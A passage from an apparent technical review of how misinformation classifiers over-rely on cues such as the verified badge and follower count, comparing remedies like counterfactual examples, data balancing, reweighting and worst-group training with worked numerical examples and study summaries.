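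Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing whether more varied examples help. They built training sets in which a superficial feature of an account's tweets always matched the label, then reversed the pattern in the test set. For example, every bot in the training set might sound cheerful and every human angry. They did this with sentiment, emotion, topic and the human values expressed, in three collections of Twitter accounts.

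One of their remedies changed only the training data. A language model rewrote tweets to reverse the feature while changing as few words as possible. Within each class, half the accounts kept their original tweets and half had them replaced with the rewritten ones, so the feature no longer predicted the label. This resembles replacing 1,900 unverified false posts with verified ones, because both balance the cue without enlarging the training set.

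The study's headline figures are hard to interpret. Accuracy fell by 32% on average, and the remedies then raised it by an average of 56%. These averages don't show that the detectors ended up more accurate than they started, even though applying one change after the other would give that result. Both are percentages of the previous score, and the second average includes some very low starting scores. In one case accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.8%, which counts as an improvement of 466% even though the detector was still wrong most of the time.

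The text detector's raw score, averaged over the four features and three collections, was about 85% after ordinary training. It fell to 46% after training with the misleading feature. Balanced data raised it to 65%, recovering about half of the loss.

Results for single cases varied widely:

| Feature and collection | Ordinary training | Misleading training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
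| Topic, TwiBot-20 | 66.3% | 16.4% | 60.7% |
| Sentiment, Cresci-2015 | 94.5% | 56.5% | 83.5% |
| Emotion, Cresci-2017 | 96.3% | 55.5% | 61.0% |
| Human values, Cresci-2015 | 91.5% | 65.9% | 63.3% |

Incomplete rewriting probably explains some of the shortfall. The language model could not reliably reverse the feature for every account, and its edits were light. The numerical summaries of the original and rewritten tweets had an average similarity of 0.993, where 1 means identical. The detector works from summaries of this kind, so its input may have barely changed for many of the rewritten tweets. The detector may also have learned from other features that correlated with the chosen one.

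The model that produces those summaries was then also trained to ignore the differences between original and rewritten tweets, which raised the average a little more, to 68%.

### Getting the new labels right

Counterexamples work only if their labels are mostly correct. In the image study, when Bender and colleagues used a teacher that accepted or rejected altered pictures at random, the classifier's performance fell to chance. They conclude that the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more pictures. This result only partly supports that conclusion, because the random teacher supplied wrong labels as well as extra pictures. The image generator's random variations are a better test of extra pictures alone, and they usually helped little.

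Wrong labels would weaken the remedy's effect on the badge weight less. If the developers mislabelled 40 of the 400 added posts as true, the weight would fall to 1.55 instead of 1.46. If they assigned the labels by coin toss, it would still fall to about 2.0, because half of the added posts would be labelled false, compared with about 5% of the original verified posts. However, the classifier would learn less about the text.

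Paired copies avoid most of this risk because switching the badge does not change the claim, so nobody has to check whether it has become false. Rewriting text is less safe. Human judges' verdicts on the rewritten posts in *Truth over Tricks* were 91.2% accurate, so a few posts may have changed their meaning.

Plyler and Chi (2025) offer some reason to think that a flawed first batch of counterexamples can still be useful in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. They worked with reviews that discuss several aspects of a product. A classifier meant to judge a beer's smell may rely on comments about its taste, because beers that smell good usually taste good too.

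Their classifier bases its decision on one sentence. To make a counterexample, they replaced that sentence with one from a review with the opposite label, then switched the altered review's label to match. A comment praising the taste could now appear in a review labelled as having a bad smell. They retrained the classifier on the original and altered reviews, used it to choose sentences more accurately, and repeated the process.

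The mathematics is simple in the case they analyse. Let α be the share of reviews in which the classifier picks the wrong sentence. After one round, the relevant sentence keeps a fraction 1 − α of its advantage over guessing, and the misleading one keeps only α. Suppose that the relevant sentence predicts the label 90% of the time, the misleading one 85%, and α is 0.27:

relevant sentence: 0.27 × 50% + 0.73 × 90% ≈ 79%

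misleading sentence: 0.73 × 50% + 0.27 × 85% ≈ 59%

Both cues have become less predictive, but the gap between them has grown from 5 percentage points to about 20, so the next classifier is less likely to rely on the misleading one. If the first classifier makes too many mistakes, the process instead strengthens the misleading cue.

Plyler and Chi measured how often human annotators had marked the chosen sentence as relevant. For beer smell, this rose from 56.0% to 77.8% after one round and to 93.6% by the end. For hotel location, it rose from 71.0% to 88.0%. For hotel cleanliness, it barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.0%, and the results varied widely between runs. The measure shows which evidence the classifier used, but not whether it became more accurate when the misleading pattern disappeared.

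To apply the same idea to a badge, a developer could instead rewrite a true post from a verified account as a false one, keep the badge, and change the label. Rewriting every post in the invented set this way, with false posts becoming true ones, would put the badge on 2,100 of 10,000 posts in each class, so its weight would again be zero. The posts in each pair would differ only in their claim, so the classifier would have to use the wording to tell them apart. But if the only change is from 40 cases of an illness to 400, the wording may contain no clue to which number is right.

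### From words and images to a single account field

The badge should be easier to neutralise than any of these text cues, because switching a 1 to a 0 changes the field completely, while a language model may remove only part of an angry tone. The switch would avoid the incomplete rewriting that probably limited Zheng and colleagues' results, and no teacher would be needed to check paired copies.

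A successful remedy for the badge would also raise overall accuracy much less, because there is less accuracy to recover. In Zheng and colleagues' biased training sets, the misleading feature matched the label for every account. In the invented set, only 21% of posts have a badge, so the classifier that passed every verified post still scored 64.2% on the reversed test set, far above the single-figure scores in *Truth over Tricks*. Developers would have to look for the improvement among false posts from verified accounts.

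In the image study, the targeted counterexamples still worked when the training data contained no exceptions to the misleading pattern. This result applies well to verified badges, since a collection might likewise contain no false posts from verified accounts. The formula would then divide by zero, and training would keep increasing the badge weight without limit. Paired copies would still put the badge on exactly half of the true posts and half of the false ones.

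The size of the recovery carries over least, because follower count and account age can stand in for the badge, whereas text cues such as vocabulary have few exact substitutes among a classifier's other inputs. The text must also be informative enough to classify posts without the badge. In the invented example, ignoring the badge works only because the classifier's reading of the text is right 80% of the time in every group. If the text contained no clues, the classifier would do no better than guessing once the badge weight was removed.

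## When do added examples fail or create a new shortcut?

A paired copy changes only the account's badge. A health ministry that loses its badge in the copy still has five million followers and a 2009 creation date, so a classifier can still recognise it. Added examples can also introduce new cues, such as the writing style of the language model that produced them.

### Follower count and account age can replace the badge

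Suppose that 90% of the verified accounts in the invented training set have more than 100,000 followers, compared with 5% of the unverified ones, and that this holds for both true and false posts. At first, follower count gives a classifier no information beyond what the badge provides. Adding a paired copy of every post cuts the badge weight to zero but doesn't change the follower counts, so 39% of the true posts and 6.7% of the false ones still show more than 100,000 followers. Follower count now has a weight of ln(0.39 ÷ 0.067), or about 1.8.

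Account age can supply most of the rest. Suppose that 90% of verified accounts and 5% of unverified ones are more than ten years old, regardless of how many followers they have. The last column of the table assumes that the classifier uses only the text and the cue named in each row.

| Cue | True posts with it | False posts with it | Weight | P(true) for the tap-water claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
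| Badge, before copying | 40% | 2% | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Badge, after copying | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.12 |
| Large following, after copying | 39% | 6.7% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Large following and old account, after copying | 32.6% | 1.9% | 2.9 | 0.70 |

With both fields, the false claim passes again. The flip test would miss this, but swapping the whole profile would reveal it.

Copying 400 false posts from unverified accounts and adding a badge to each copy has a similar flaw, because nearly all the copies still show small follower counts. The badge weight falls to about 1.5 on average. But accounts with both a badge and a large following still supply 36% of the true posts and only 2.0% of the false ones, so that combination has a weight of 2.9, barely less than before. A classifier that can combine fields may learn to discount the badge on small accounts but rely on it as much as before on large ones,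 where a missed false post spreads furthest.

False posts that verified accounts actually published mostly avoid this problem, because they come with real follower counts and account ages. If developers have only copied posts, they can swap in the whole profile instead of only the badge, but the classifier then also loses whatever an account's age properly indicates about its reliability.

No published study appears to have measured how much of the badge's influence these fields recover. The nearest evidence is from *When More is Less*, in which Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospitals. Although the networks were not trained to identify the hospital, a simple classifier could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the networks' internal summaries of the images, even hospitals absent from training. Another network,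 trained to identify the hospital, picked the right one out of four 73% of the time from a square of eight by eight pixels. Account profiles differ from X-rays, but these results suggest that removing one mark of a source may not hide the source.

### When a language model writes the missing posts

Suppose that a language model writes all 400 of the added false posts from verified accounts, in a style that appears nowhere else in the data. The classifier can then label them correctly by learning that this style means "false", without changing how it uses the badge. The data still has 2,000 true and 100 false human-written posts with a badge, so the tap-water claim, which a person wrote, still gets 0.73. The classifier may now also flag a true announcement that a ministry drafts with the same language model.

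Generating true posts as well as false ones would stop the language model's style from indicating falsehood. This might not be enough, because a network that detects the style can learn to give the verified badge one weight in generated posts and another in human-written ones. Running every post through the same language model, in both training and use, removes the difference in style.

Even light editing by people can leave a trace that a model can detect. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. BERT could then tell the edited reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. This doesn't show that a sentiment classifier would use the trace.

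Adding generated misinformation to the training data has also done little to improve accuracy. In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*, Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether a tweet supports a false claim about COVID-19, opposes it or does neither. They started with 5,000 pairs of claims and tweets and added four times as many artificial ones. Some came from language models prompted with three examples to write a new tweet for a given claim and label. Others came from simpler methods, such as swapping words for synonyms or translating a tweet into another language and back.

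The scores below are averages over five training runs. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Source of the added tweets | Macro F1 | Outputs classed as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.793 | 3.8% |
| Translation and back | 0.789 | |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.787 | 4.6% |
| Synonyms and word swaps | 0.783 | |
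| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 0.765 | 12.6% |
| Random punctuation | 0.722 | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.692 | 18.7% |

The best language model beat translation by 0.004, and two of the four did worse than adding no examples. The gains were inconsistent with smaller training sets, from 100 pairs upwards.

Choi and colleagues attribute this partly to safeguards. Some models refused to write misinformation, and the models that refused most often also gave the worst scores. But the team filtered out the refusals, and losing a fifth of the added examples can hardly explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo's tweets did so much harm. Another problem they describe, "task flipping", may matter more. They asked GPT-4o for four tweets supporting the claim that boiled garlic cures COVID-19, and one of the four said that it doesn't. Such a tweet enters training with the wrong label. In a set of false posts from verified accounts,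 the equivalent would be an official debunking labelled as false, even though platforms want to keep such posts up.

The study used no account data, kept the original proportions of the labels, and drew its test tweets from the same collections as its training tweets. It therefore did not test whether generated posts can break a misleading pattern, or whether the classifier learned the generators' style. Newer language models may also refuse more or fewer requests than the ones in the study.

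### How combining collections can create a correlation

Merging two collections can make the badge predictive even if it predicts nothing in either of them. Suppose that one collection consists mostly of debunked rumours and the other mostly of ordinary news:

| | Posts | Share false | Share with a badge, among true and false posts alike | Badge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour collection | 5,000 | 80% | 5% | 0 |
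| News collection | 5,000 | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Both together | 10,000 | 45% | 50% of true posts, 11% of false ones | 1.5 |

In the merged data, a badge suggests that a post came from the news collection, where most posts are true.

Compton and colleagues found this effect in real data. They compared networks trained on one hospital's X-rays with networks trained on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, and tested both on images from the two hospitals. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the added images came from one of the hospitals in the test and should have helped. When the team kept the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

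The likely cause is that diseases are more common at some hospitals than at others. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so recognising the hospital helps a network guess the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on images where that guess was right and fell where it was wrong, as expected if the network used the shortcut.

The damage also depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on which hospital an image came from when the image is hard to read. If so, misinformation is probably more like pneumonia, since it is often impossible to tell from a claim's text whether it is true.

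To fix this, the researchers discarded healthy images from one hospital until the disease was equally common at both. In the example above, developers would discard true posts from the news collection until 80% of the remaining posts were false. This would return the badge weight to zero but remove 4,375 of the 10,000 posts.

In the X-ray study, this balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful mergers, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of those. It also worsened 26 of the 61 helpful mergers, probably because it discarded data. Developers who merge collections should therefore compare the worst-group accuracy of three classifiers: one trained on a single collection, one on both, and one on both after balancing.

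### How far should balancing go?

Even when the badge is equally common among true and false posts, it can still help predict the label in combination with another feature. Suppose that verified accounts post only true health news and false celebrity gossip, unverified accounts post only false health news and true celebrity gossip, and the training data has equal numbers of all four kinds of post. The badge and each topic then appear on half of the true posts and half of the false ones, so neither badge nor topic alone predicts the label, but a classifier that combines them can label every post correctly.

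In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) respond to a proposal by Gardner and others that every word should be equally common under every label, so that no single word predicts the label. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word is balanced, but a program can memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would fix that, but the program could still memorise longer phrases. Balancing every phrase up to the length of the longest document would remove everything that a program could learn from.

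Developers of language tests have tried to filter out questions that a model can answer through simple cues, but larger models have soon scored well on the filtered tests. Scores on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky interpret this as an arms race in which models find ever subtler cues. The scores alone don't prove that, because the models may also have become better at the task.

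Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument against balancing is strong when it applies to every cue, but much weaker when it applies to a single field such as the verified badge. If each post appears both with and without the badge, under the same label, the badge adds no information about the label, either alone or combined with the text, and the text stays unchanged. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

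Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection applies more directly to the badge. People rely on likely assumptions when they lack information, and a program should be able to do the same. If asked who the president of the United States is, it should name the current one, even though the right answer would differ in a conversation about 2019 or a television series. By the same reasoning, a classifier that can't tell from the text whether a toxin is in the water might reasonably assume that the water company knows. But the company's record supports that assumption much better than its badge does. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, where the default guess harms people, and a classifier that removes posts because their authors lack a badge comes close to that exception.

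*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) helps separate the cues worth balancing from the rest. In an imagined set of restaurant reviews, pizza gets praise and sushi gets complaints. The dish predicts the verdict, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change whether the reviewer was pleased. The word "isn't" may be equally common in good and bad reviews, yet deleting it from a sentence reverses the meaning. Correlations alone don't show which cues affect the label, so developers also need to know something about the subject. The verified badge, like the dish, predicts the label in the data but doesn't affect it, and Eisenstein recommends concentrating on cues of this kind.

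Unlike the verified badge, many cues in a post's wording help determine the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that this is true of most features researchers call spurious in language tasks, including negation, and that a model should not ignore them. If a developer added examples so that neither the badge nor the word "not" predicted the label, the classifier would become worse at understanding posts.

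### Why rewritten examples have given mixed results

Most research on counterfactual data concerns rewriting a text so that its label changes, and the findings conflict.

Kaushik and colleagues made the original case for training on rewritten examples. They had workers rewrite about 1,700 training reviews to reverse their sentiment. A simple classifier trained only on the originals scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on rewritten ones, about the same as guessing. When trained on both, it scored 83.7% and 87.3% respectively. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" had predicted sentiment in the original reviews. The workers left these words in place, so they now appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews and lost their influence on the classifier.

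The benefit extended to other kinds of text. With the same total number of reviews, BERT trained on the mixed set did better than BERT trained on originals alone on Amazon products (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). Rewriting each review took about five minutes.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested the other dataset from that project in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. The dataset uses the same sentence-pair task as the main UNMASK experiment. The researchers trained RoBERTa on an augmented set of 8,300 examples, some of them rewritten, and separately on 8,300 ordinary examples. The model trained on the augmented set did no better on sentences from new sources. On test sentences with an irrelevant negation added, it did worse than the model trained on the ordinary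 set, and worse than one trained on the 1,700 original examples alone. The augmented set was also less varied, with about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer the explanation that a model learns to give less weight to whatever workers leave unchanged when they edit an example, whether it was misleading or useful. If a worker changes "two children are eating" to "two children are drinking" and the label changes too, the word "two" now appears under both labels. The model learns to ignore it, even though the number of children would determine the label in another example.

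Their experiments support this. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new edits of the same kind but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3% on the negation edits. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on new sources rose as the edits became more varied. Rewriting examples helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000, which may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found no advantage with 8,300. Workers also tended to create contradictions by adding words like "not", which strengthened an old shortcut.

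If developers turn true posts from verified accounts into false ones by changing a number, the classifier learns to ignore the verified badge, as intended. But it also learns to ignore sensational language, missing sources and anything else the rewriting left unchanged, and those may be useful signs of falsehood. Developers should therefore vary what they change, for example by altering a number in one post, inventing a quotation in another and moving a real event to the wrong city in a third.

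Paired copies don't have this drawback, because they leave sensational language as common in false posts as before. The negative results for counterfactual data are a reason to be cautious about rewritten posts, but they give little reason to avoid switching a field in a copied post.

Later work has tried to keep the benefits of rewriting without the narrow focus. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to film reviews. Training on these worked better than training on the workers' minimal edits on most tests with new kinds of text, which is some evidence that generated examples need not be worse than human ones. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the workers' edits but changed the training. Its method presents each original together with its rewritten version, and adds a training term that pulls the numerical summaries of texts with the same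 label together and pushes those with different labels apart. Since the comparison includes many unrelated texts, the model has to use more than the edited words. The method beat its rivals on three of four outside test sets for both sentiment and sentence pairs, though some of the gains were slight.

### When the badge policy changes

Examples collected under one badge policy can mislead a classifier after the policy changes. Suppose developers merge the original invented set with the one that represents paid badges. The badge then appears on 30% of the true posts and 16% of the false ones, which gives it a weight of about 0.6. That is too low for the old badge, whose weight was 3.0, and too high for the new one, whose correct weight is −0.4. Developers can avoid this error by recording which policy applied to each post and treating the two badges as separate fields.

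Yee (2025), in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, argues that fixed training sets, however large, become outdated because communities judge misinformation by their own standards, and those standards shift. The posts a classifier has to label then differ from the ones it was trained on. Of three possible responses, Yee considers larger fixed sets inadequate, social engineering unethical, and dynamic sampling, the repeated collection of new examples, the best. Even so, Yee expects little from these classifiers and regards them as closer to recommender systems than to detectors of truth.

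The invented numbers support Yee's point about size. Adding ten thousand more posts from the old policy would leave the badge weight at 3.0, when it should now be −0.4. Building ever larger collections also poses a practical problem, because misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label it (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024, *Yesterday's News*).

But a fixed training set can handle this change if it includes a paired copy of every post, because the badge then has zero weight under any policy. The tap-water claim from a verified account would get 0.12, close to the correct 0.08 under paid badges, and the classifier would still flag it. This protection doesn't extend to follower count or new topics, so it is more an exception to Yee's argument than a refutation.

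Repeated sampling is also less effective if developers keep old posts. Suppose they add 1,000 newly labelled posts a week, half of them false, to the original 10,000. After ten weeks under the paid policy, the badge weight is still about 0.6. It takes 38 weeks to reach zero and never reaches −0.4. Training on only the latest four weeks of posts would give a weight of about −0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.1, but the classifier would then have only 4,000 posts to learn wording from, instead of tens of thousands. A compromise is to keep the text of the old posts and blank out their badges.

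Some experimental evidence supports adding examples in rounds. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, found that classifiers trained on several well-known COVID-19 datasets failed on kinds of posts that those datasets had left out. They repeatedly picked difficult posts from discussions that predate the pandemic and added them to the training data, which made the classifiers more robust. Nobody had to label these posts, since a post from before the pandemic can't be misinformation about it. But this method can't supply false posts from verified accounts, and because the added posts were old, the study did not test whether a classifier can keep up with a changing platform.

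The main drawback of Yee's proposal is the amount of labelling it requires. If 1% of a platform's posts are false, finding 500 false ones a week by random sampling means checking 50,000 posts. Developers would be tempted to use fact-checkers' lists instead, but those lists over-represent prominent accounts, so each new batch could reintroduce a misleading correlation between the verification badge and the label.

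Yee's premise about community standards is more debatable than the advice based on it, because whether officials found a toxin in the tap water does not depend on anyone's preferences. But the case for fresh examples doesn't need the premise, because X changed what its badge meant without any change in what people count as false.

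## What other remedies are there, and how do they compare?

Developers who can't find enough counterexamples can instead change which fields the classifier receives, how much weight each training post gets, or how the network learns. Researchers have tested most of these methods on other cues, but apparently not on a verified badge. The badge figures below therefore come from the invented training set again.

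### Removing the badge

The simplest remedy is to delete the verified field and retrain the classifier. This needs no counterexamples, and a change in a platform's badge policy can no longer directly cause errors. But it discards useful information wherever verified accounts are more accurate, which led to a loss of 3.2 percentage points in the earlier comparison.

Deletion has the same weakness as paired copies, because the classifier can rely on follower count and account age instead of the badge, and the tap-water claim still gets 0.70. A neutrally worded post from a local water company with a badge and 3,000 followers scored 0.95 with the badge, but a classifier that relies on follower count instead gives it 0.40. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model with several misleading cues. Neutralising more of the cues never lowered accuracy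 in the worst group, but it could lower accuracy in others.

The text can reveal the source too. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on collections that each combined two sources, without giving it the source as an input. In training, one label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and they reversed this pattern for the test. Worst-group accuracy averaged only 57% on three such collections, and was 37% on the one where the task was to predict deaths from hospital notes.

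Developers could also keep the badge in training and blank it out only at prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did the equivalent in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land. A network trained on these pictures scored 73.8% in the worst group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

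A badge has no neutral value like plain grey, because 0 already means "unverified" and the classifier subtracts 0.5 for it. Developers who set every badge to 0 would have to correct for that deduction on every post.

### Hiding the badge at random

Another option is to hide the badge on a random half of the training posts by setting it to a third value, "unknown", instead of 1 or 0. The network has to classify those posts without the badge, so it keeps getting a strong signal for learning from the text. It also performs well if the badge is missing later, giving the tap-water claim a score of 0.12.

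But when the badge is visible, the claim still gets 0.73. Random hiding removes badges from true and false posts in the same proportion, so visible badges remain twenty times as common on true posts as on false ones. Using 0 for "hidden" doesn't help either, because the badge would then appear on 20% of true posts and 1% of false ones, which is the same ratio.

Random hiding is more useful as a precaution. If hackers take over official accounts, or a platform starts selling badges, developers can set the field to "unknown" everywhere without training a new classifier.

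### Counting some posts more, or discarding others

Reweighting keeps every post but makes the rare ones count for more. To make the badge as common among false posts as among true ones, each of the 100 false posts from verified accounts must count about 33 times. Those 100 posts then carry 40% of the total weight on false posts, and one wrong label among them does as much damage as 33 wrong labels elsewhere. A standard formula shows how much this shrinks the data in effect:

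effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights ≈ 1,500

With these weights, the 10,000 posts are about as informative as 1,500 equally weighted ones. A smaller factor loses less information, but the classifier still relies partly on the badge.

Unlike deletion, reweighting also stops follower count from predicting truth. It uses real false posts from verified accounts, with their real profiles, so after reweighting, 39% of both true and false posts come from accounts with more than 100,000 followers. This works because follower count in the invented set is related to truth only through the badge. If follower count also predicted truth by itself, developers would have to balance it and the badge together. Splitting accounts into large and small would make eight groups, the smallest with only 10 posts. Tan and colleagues describe balancing on continuous quantities, such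 as an exact follower count, as an open problem.

Developers can instead discard posts from the larger groups, which is called subsampling. Cutting all four groups to 100 posts each would leave only 400 of the 10,000. A milder version discards all but 61 of the 2,000 true posts from verified accounts and keeps every other post. The badge then appears on 2% of both true and false posts, and 8,061 posts remain. But only 161 of those come from verified accounts, so the classifier learns little about how such accounts write.

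Throwing away data works surprisingly well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares both methods with ordinary training and with worst-group training, described below, on four standard tasks. Each task has a misleading cue: the person's sex when recognising blond hair, the background when telling water birds from land birds, words such as "never" when judging pairs of sentences, and the mention of a demographic group when detecting toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

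| Training method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Worst-group training | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling was also the fastest, at 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for worst-group training.

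Reweighting is less effective in large networks because they can fit every training example. Once the error on a post is close to zero, multiplying it by 33 changes almost nothing. Developers therefore need regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits the training data, for example by stopping training early. With little regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting but only 1.5 for subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a mathematical reason for subsampling's success. It proves that, for one simple type of classifier, equalising the groups reduces worst-group error when extreme values are common in the data.

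Balancing did much worse than worst-group training on the sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the misleading words appear in few of the examples (about 7%), so balancing discards a lot of data to remove a mild cue. The badge may be closer to the sentence pairs than to the bird pictures, since it appears on only 21% of the invented posts, whereas every bird picture has a background.

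For every method in the table, even ordinary training, the researchers chose the network's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which are examples held out for that purpose. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered the four averages by 10 to 17 points. Developers can therefore gain a good deal just by comparing versions of an ordinary classifier on the four groups, as long as they have some false posts from verified accounts to test them on.

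### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a method that adjusts the weights during training. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, tries to minimise the loss (the measure of error used in training) of whichever group has the highest loss:

1. Give the groups equal weights.
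2. Measure the loss on some examples from each group.
3. Raise the weights of the groups with high losses.
4. Adjust the network, counting each example according to its group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the invented set, false posts from verified accounts would start with the highest loss, so training would give them more weight and the classifier would rely less on the badge. If the text is equally informative in every group, the ideal classifier ignores the badge, because treating it as a sign of either truth or falsehood would make the classifier do worse on one of the two verified groups.

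The method could also overcorrect. If false posts from verified accounts are better written than other false posts, training may teach the classifier to treat the badge as a sign of falsehood, until it misjudges true posts from verified accounts just as badly.

Group DRO depends on regularisation as well. When networks fitted the training data perfectly, it scored 41.1% in the worst group on hair colour, the same as ordinary training. With early stopping, it scored 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training. In a further comparison with more tuning, protecting the rare groups lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points across three tasks, relative to ordinary training.

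### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines features that the earlier layers extract. The test with grey backgrounds suggested that the network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final decision. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore train a network normally, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size.

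This raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair colour, from 74.9% to 92.9% on birds, from 65.9% to 74.7% on sentence pairs and from 55.6% to 70.1% on toxic comments. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

For the badge, a balanced set would contain at most 400 posts, including all 100 false posts from verified accounts. Those posts should be ones the network wasn't trained on, because reusing training data worked less well, and developers also need some of them for testing. The method does have an advantage here, because 79% of the invented posts have no badge, so the network must learn to use the text to separate the true ones from the false ones.

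Retraining the last layer leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so they may still carry information about the badge. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes the related point that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network's internal features are independent of a misleading cue. If developers later retrain the last layer on unbalanced posts, the classifier could start relying on the badge again.

### Recent comparisons disagree about the best method

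Tan and colleagues ran the comparison closest to the badge problem, using text in which the link between sources and labels reverses. They also tested three collections where the cues were a patient's sex, the genre of a text, and whether a comment mentions Black people. The table gives average worst-group accuracy after the reversal.

| Training method | Mixed sources | Other cues |
|---|---|---|
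| Ordinary | 57% | 38% |
| Discarding examples from larger groups | 65% | 62% |
| Repeating examples from smaller groups | 64% | 56% |
| Retraining the last layer | 60% | 52% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59% | 42% |
| Worst-group training | 57% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 34% |

Balancing the data clearly did best, and worst-group training (group DRO) brought no gain. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025), however, found that group DRO was the best of the methods that use group labels on sentence-pair tasks. A new method that doesn't use those labels beat it by 3.9% on out-of-distribution data. Group DRO's success seems to vary a lot with the task and the tuning, so balancing is the safer first choice.

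Ravuru and Srivastava also found that the ranking of methods can reverse from one task to another. One of their methods was a version of product of experts, which trains a small model on the misleading cues alone and gives less weight to examples that this model already predicts confidently. With BERT, it raised accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on sentence pairs designed to mislead through similar wording, while retraining the last layer did not help. On toxic comments, retraining the last layer did better, by about seven points in the worst group. Erasing the cues from BERT's internal features did the most damage, lowering accuracy by about 15 points on ordinary sentence pairs.

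Many of these methods are designed to avoid labelling the cue, because someone would have to look at every photograph and note its background. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, weights each training example using group labels only for the validation data, and matches or beats several methods that use group labels for all the training data. Avoiding this work matters little for verification badges, which are already recorded in the data, whereas false posts from verified accounts are scarce.

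Invariant risk minimisation looks for a single rule that works across several environments, such as different periods. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that the method doesn't need labels for the cue, but that the link between cue and answer must vary across the environments. Posts from before and after X began selling badges could provide that variation. However, the method gained only 2 to 4 points in the table.

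### Giving the cue its own branch

Names can mislead a misinformation classifier just as badges can. In the Weibo data from *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022), 97% of the items from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump were real, but only 33% of those from 2018 were.

Their system, ENDEF, trains two models together. A side branch receives only the names of people, places and other entities, while the main detector reads the whole text. During training, the system combines their scores:

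combined score = 0.8 × main detector's score + 0.2 × side branch's score

An extra loss trains the side branch to predict the label by itself, so that this branch, rather than the main detector, learns the link between names and labels. The system then uses only the main detector to make predictions.

Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five detectors, trained them on items up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. Macro F1 rose by 0.011 to 0.026 on Weibo and by 0.001 to 0.011 on English celebrity news. On ten months of data from a working detection system, where real items outnumbered fake ones by 40 to 1, the relative gains were 0.6% to 2.6%. These gains are small but consistent, and the side branch may not account for all of them, because ENDEF also hid random words or names during training and the team did not test the two measures separately.

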